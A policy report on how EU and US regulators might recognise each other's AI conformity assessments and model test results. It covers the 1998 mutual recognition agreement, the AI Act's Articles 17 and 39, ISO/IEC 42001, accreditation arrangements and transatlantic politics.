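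The members have already tested agents together for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the exercise and the EU took part, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A joint exercise can show where laboratories' methods differ, which a regulator would want to know before relying on a foreign report, but it doesn't commit any member to accept another's findings.

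### Crosswalks between frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items in one framework to those in another. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one for the AI RMF and AI Verify. AI Verify is a voluntary framework and software toolkit that companies use to check their own AI systems against 11 principles, such as fairness and robustness. NIST's website also has crosswalks to ISO/IEC 42001 and Japan's AI guidelines for business. NIST's comparison of the AI RMF with the EU's AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal.

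A chatbot firm in Singapore that had finished AI Verify's checks could use the crosswalk to find the AI RMF items it had probably covered. That would save some paperwork, but the crosswalk compares the frameworks' criteria, not how well a company has met them. Two firms could both claim to have tested for robustness even if one had sent 50 prompts and the other 5,000. NIST and the Singaporean authority don't issue certificates for these frameworks, so a firm has no official status to transfer between them.

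### One result, two governments

The Code sets conditions on external evaluators' expertise, security and independence but not their nationality, and several of the best-known evaluators are American or British. The developer can therefore send the California laboratory's report to the AI Office with its Model Report, and give the same report to CAISI. Neither body has committed to accepting it as sufficient. The AI Office might want more than 50 attempts, and CAISI might prefer to run its own test.

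Results from the US government's own tests are harder to reuse in the EU because CAISI's findings are confidential and the NSA's benchmarks are classified. A developer using CAISI would also need other evaluators for two of the Code's four risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Secrecy can also reduce the value of a private report. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute recommends disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details, such as data on chemical weapons. That is sensible, but a foreign official with such a report couldn't repeat the test and would have to trust the laboratory.

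### Article 39 and the 1998 agreement

Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, an assessment body from outside the EU can do a notified body's work, such as issuing certificates, only if the EU has an agreement with its country. The body must also meet the requirements for European bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 127* says the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements.

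Without an agreement, an American testing company can set up a subsidiary in an EU country and apply for designation there. UL owns a notified body in Denmark that assesses other products. A European notified body can also subcontract tests to an American laboratory, but it still makes the decision itself.

The EU and the US have had a mutual recognition agreement since 1998, but none of its six annexes covers AI. The annexes to the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) cover telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational craft, medicines manufacturing and medical devices. In *Technology industries on both sides of the Atlantic* (2024), the trade associations ITI and Orgalim asked governments to extend the agreement to AI.

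Under the agreement, each side proposes assessors from its own territory. The other side has 60 days to confirm or oppose a proposal, and can take 30 more to check evidence that an assessor isn't competent. A listed American laboratory can then assess a radio bound for Europe against European rules. Neither side accepts the other's standards, and each can still take a dangerous product off its market. Manufacturers therefore need two certificates, as ITI and Orgalim acknowledge, but a single local body could issue both.

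The position is less clear for AI inside a product that the agreement covers. Radio equipment and medical devices appear in Annex I of the AI Act, so an assessor may have to check the Act's requirements along with the older ones. When either side adds assessment procedures that affect one of its annexes, the agreement requires the two sides to discuss bringing those procedures within its scope. Until they do so, an American laboratory shouldn't assume that its existing listing covers AI.

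A signed annex can also take decades to work. The United States and European Union had to rewrite their 1998 annex on medicines manufacturing before they could put it fully into effect. They signed the new version, the *Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* (2017), and the US Food and Drug Administration then assessed 28 European authorities, finishing in July 2019. Its officials were comparing inspection procedures that both sides had used for years, and AI regulators don't have equivalent procedures yet.

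Recognition can also lapse, as it did for Swiss medical device manufacturers when the EU's new device rules took effect in 2021. They then had to meet the same obligations as other foreign manufacturers. Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) reports that a new package of agreements may restore recognition.

### Accreditors who accept each other's work

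Accreditation bodies have their own international arrangements, which don't depend on trade negotiations. UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has managed the arrangements since 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. It took over from two older associations, one for laboratories and inspection bodies and one for certifiers. ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, says the new organisation's first members included 156 accreditation bodies.

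If the American body ANAB accredits a laboratory to run a defined test, a Spanish buyer can rely on the accredited result without sending its own assessors to the United States, because other members of the recognition arrangements accept ANAB's judgement of the laboratory's competence. This system already works for certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001. It could work for AI test reports too, once there are settled test methods against which to judge a laboratory's competence. But the arrangements don't make an American laboratory a notified body or change what European law requires.

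### From ISO/IEC 42001 to Article 17

A Texan company that sells CV-screening software might already hold an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and expect it to satisfy the AI Act. It doesn't, because the standard and Article 17, the Act's duty to run a quality management system, ask for different things:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those the organisation includes in its scope | Every high-risk system the provider sells in the EU |
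| Risks | Risks to the organisation and effects on people, judged by its own criteria | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| After sale | Monitoring and incident controls the organisation selects | Monitoring of systems in use and reports of serious incidents to authorities |
| Legal compliance | General attention to the laws that apply | A written strategy covering conformity assessment and changes to the system |

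The Texan company's certificate might cover the team that runs its internal chatbot but not its CV-screening software. Even if it covers the software, the auditor might not have checked whether staff know which Polish authority to tell if the software starts rejecting every applicant over 50.

EN 18286, now cited in the Official Journal, is meant to fill this gap. JTC 21 wrote it around Article 17, so a company that follows it has to plan for matters such as incident reports and conformity assessment. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Arthur Cox, states that providers who implement the standard will benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Texan company could keep much of what it built for ISO/IEC 42001, including its internal audits and records, and add the missing parts. It wouldn't need a certificate for EN 18286, because it assesses its own software.

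### Washington and Brussels

CAISI would be a natural technical partner for the AI Office in any agreement on testing. But its mandate, published by NIST, includes representing US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. When the Network announced its first areas of consensus in February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

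The Commission insists that it will keep its rules. In June 2026 European officials went to Washington for talks on a digital dialogue, with AI on the agenda. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier asserted the EU's sovereign right to regulate any economic activity on its territory, while the US State Department called for deregulation and cooperation on AI and chips, according to the Armenian news report *Բրյուսելը հակադարձում է Թրամփի տեխնոլոգիական սպառնալիքներին* (mitk.am, 2026). Virkkunen later played down the gap between the two sides in Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), pointing to the role of American courts. Brussels had so far failed to persuade Trump, but in November the EU was renewing its push for global AI rules after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk.

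Washington's complaints extend well beyond AI to European taxes on digital services. European Pravda's *Брюссель і Вашингтон домовились про новий діалог щодо цифрового ринку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also describes repeated American criticism of two EU laws, one on illegal online content and one on abuse of market power. Mutual recognition of AI assessments is a smaller question, because the Commission could let an American laboratory assess AI systems under the AI Act without changing the Act's requirements. The US government could present this as a way to cut costs for American exporters, but it might still refuse, because designating laboratories to apply the Act would make the law look more legitimate.

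The US also has little to offer in return. Federal law does not generally require AI systems to be certified, so an agreement would give European assessors hardly any new work, while American assessors would gain access to the European market. US negotiators could offer something else, such as a promise that federal buyers will accept European test reports.

### A first act of recognition

The first AI-related assessment done on one side of the Atlantic to have legal effect on the other may well be about cybersecurity. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the US and EU promised to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity and to make conformity assessment easier in more industrial sectors. They didn't mention AI testing. *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), by the technology trade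 association DIGITALEUROPE, proposes starting with a few defined product categories. Experts would first compare the two sides' rules and test methods. Each side would then accept test results from the other's assessment bodies for agreed requirements.

Such an agreement could affect AI without mentioning it. A system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so an American body's assessment under the first law could count towards the second. For example, if a company in Ohio made the stadium cameras, a local laboratory could check whether hackers can break into them, but the company might still need a European notified body to check how often the cameras mistake one fan for another.

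The most capable models have no certificate to recognise, so a first step for them could be simpler than a treaty. The AI Office could announce that it will treat an automated benchmark run according to the Network's guidance as methodologically sound, wherever the laboratory is. CAISI could let developers pass its results to the Office. Before going further, the two bodies could have one American and one European laboratory run the same 50 attempted break-ins on the same version of a model. If one laboratory counted 9 successes and the other 10, officials would have some reason to rely on either. If the counts were 9 and 25, officials would have to find out why before either government accepted the other's tests.
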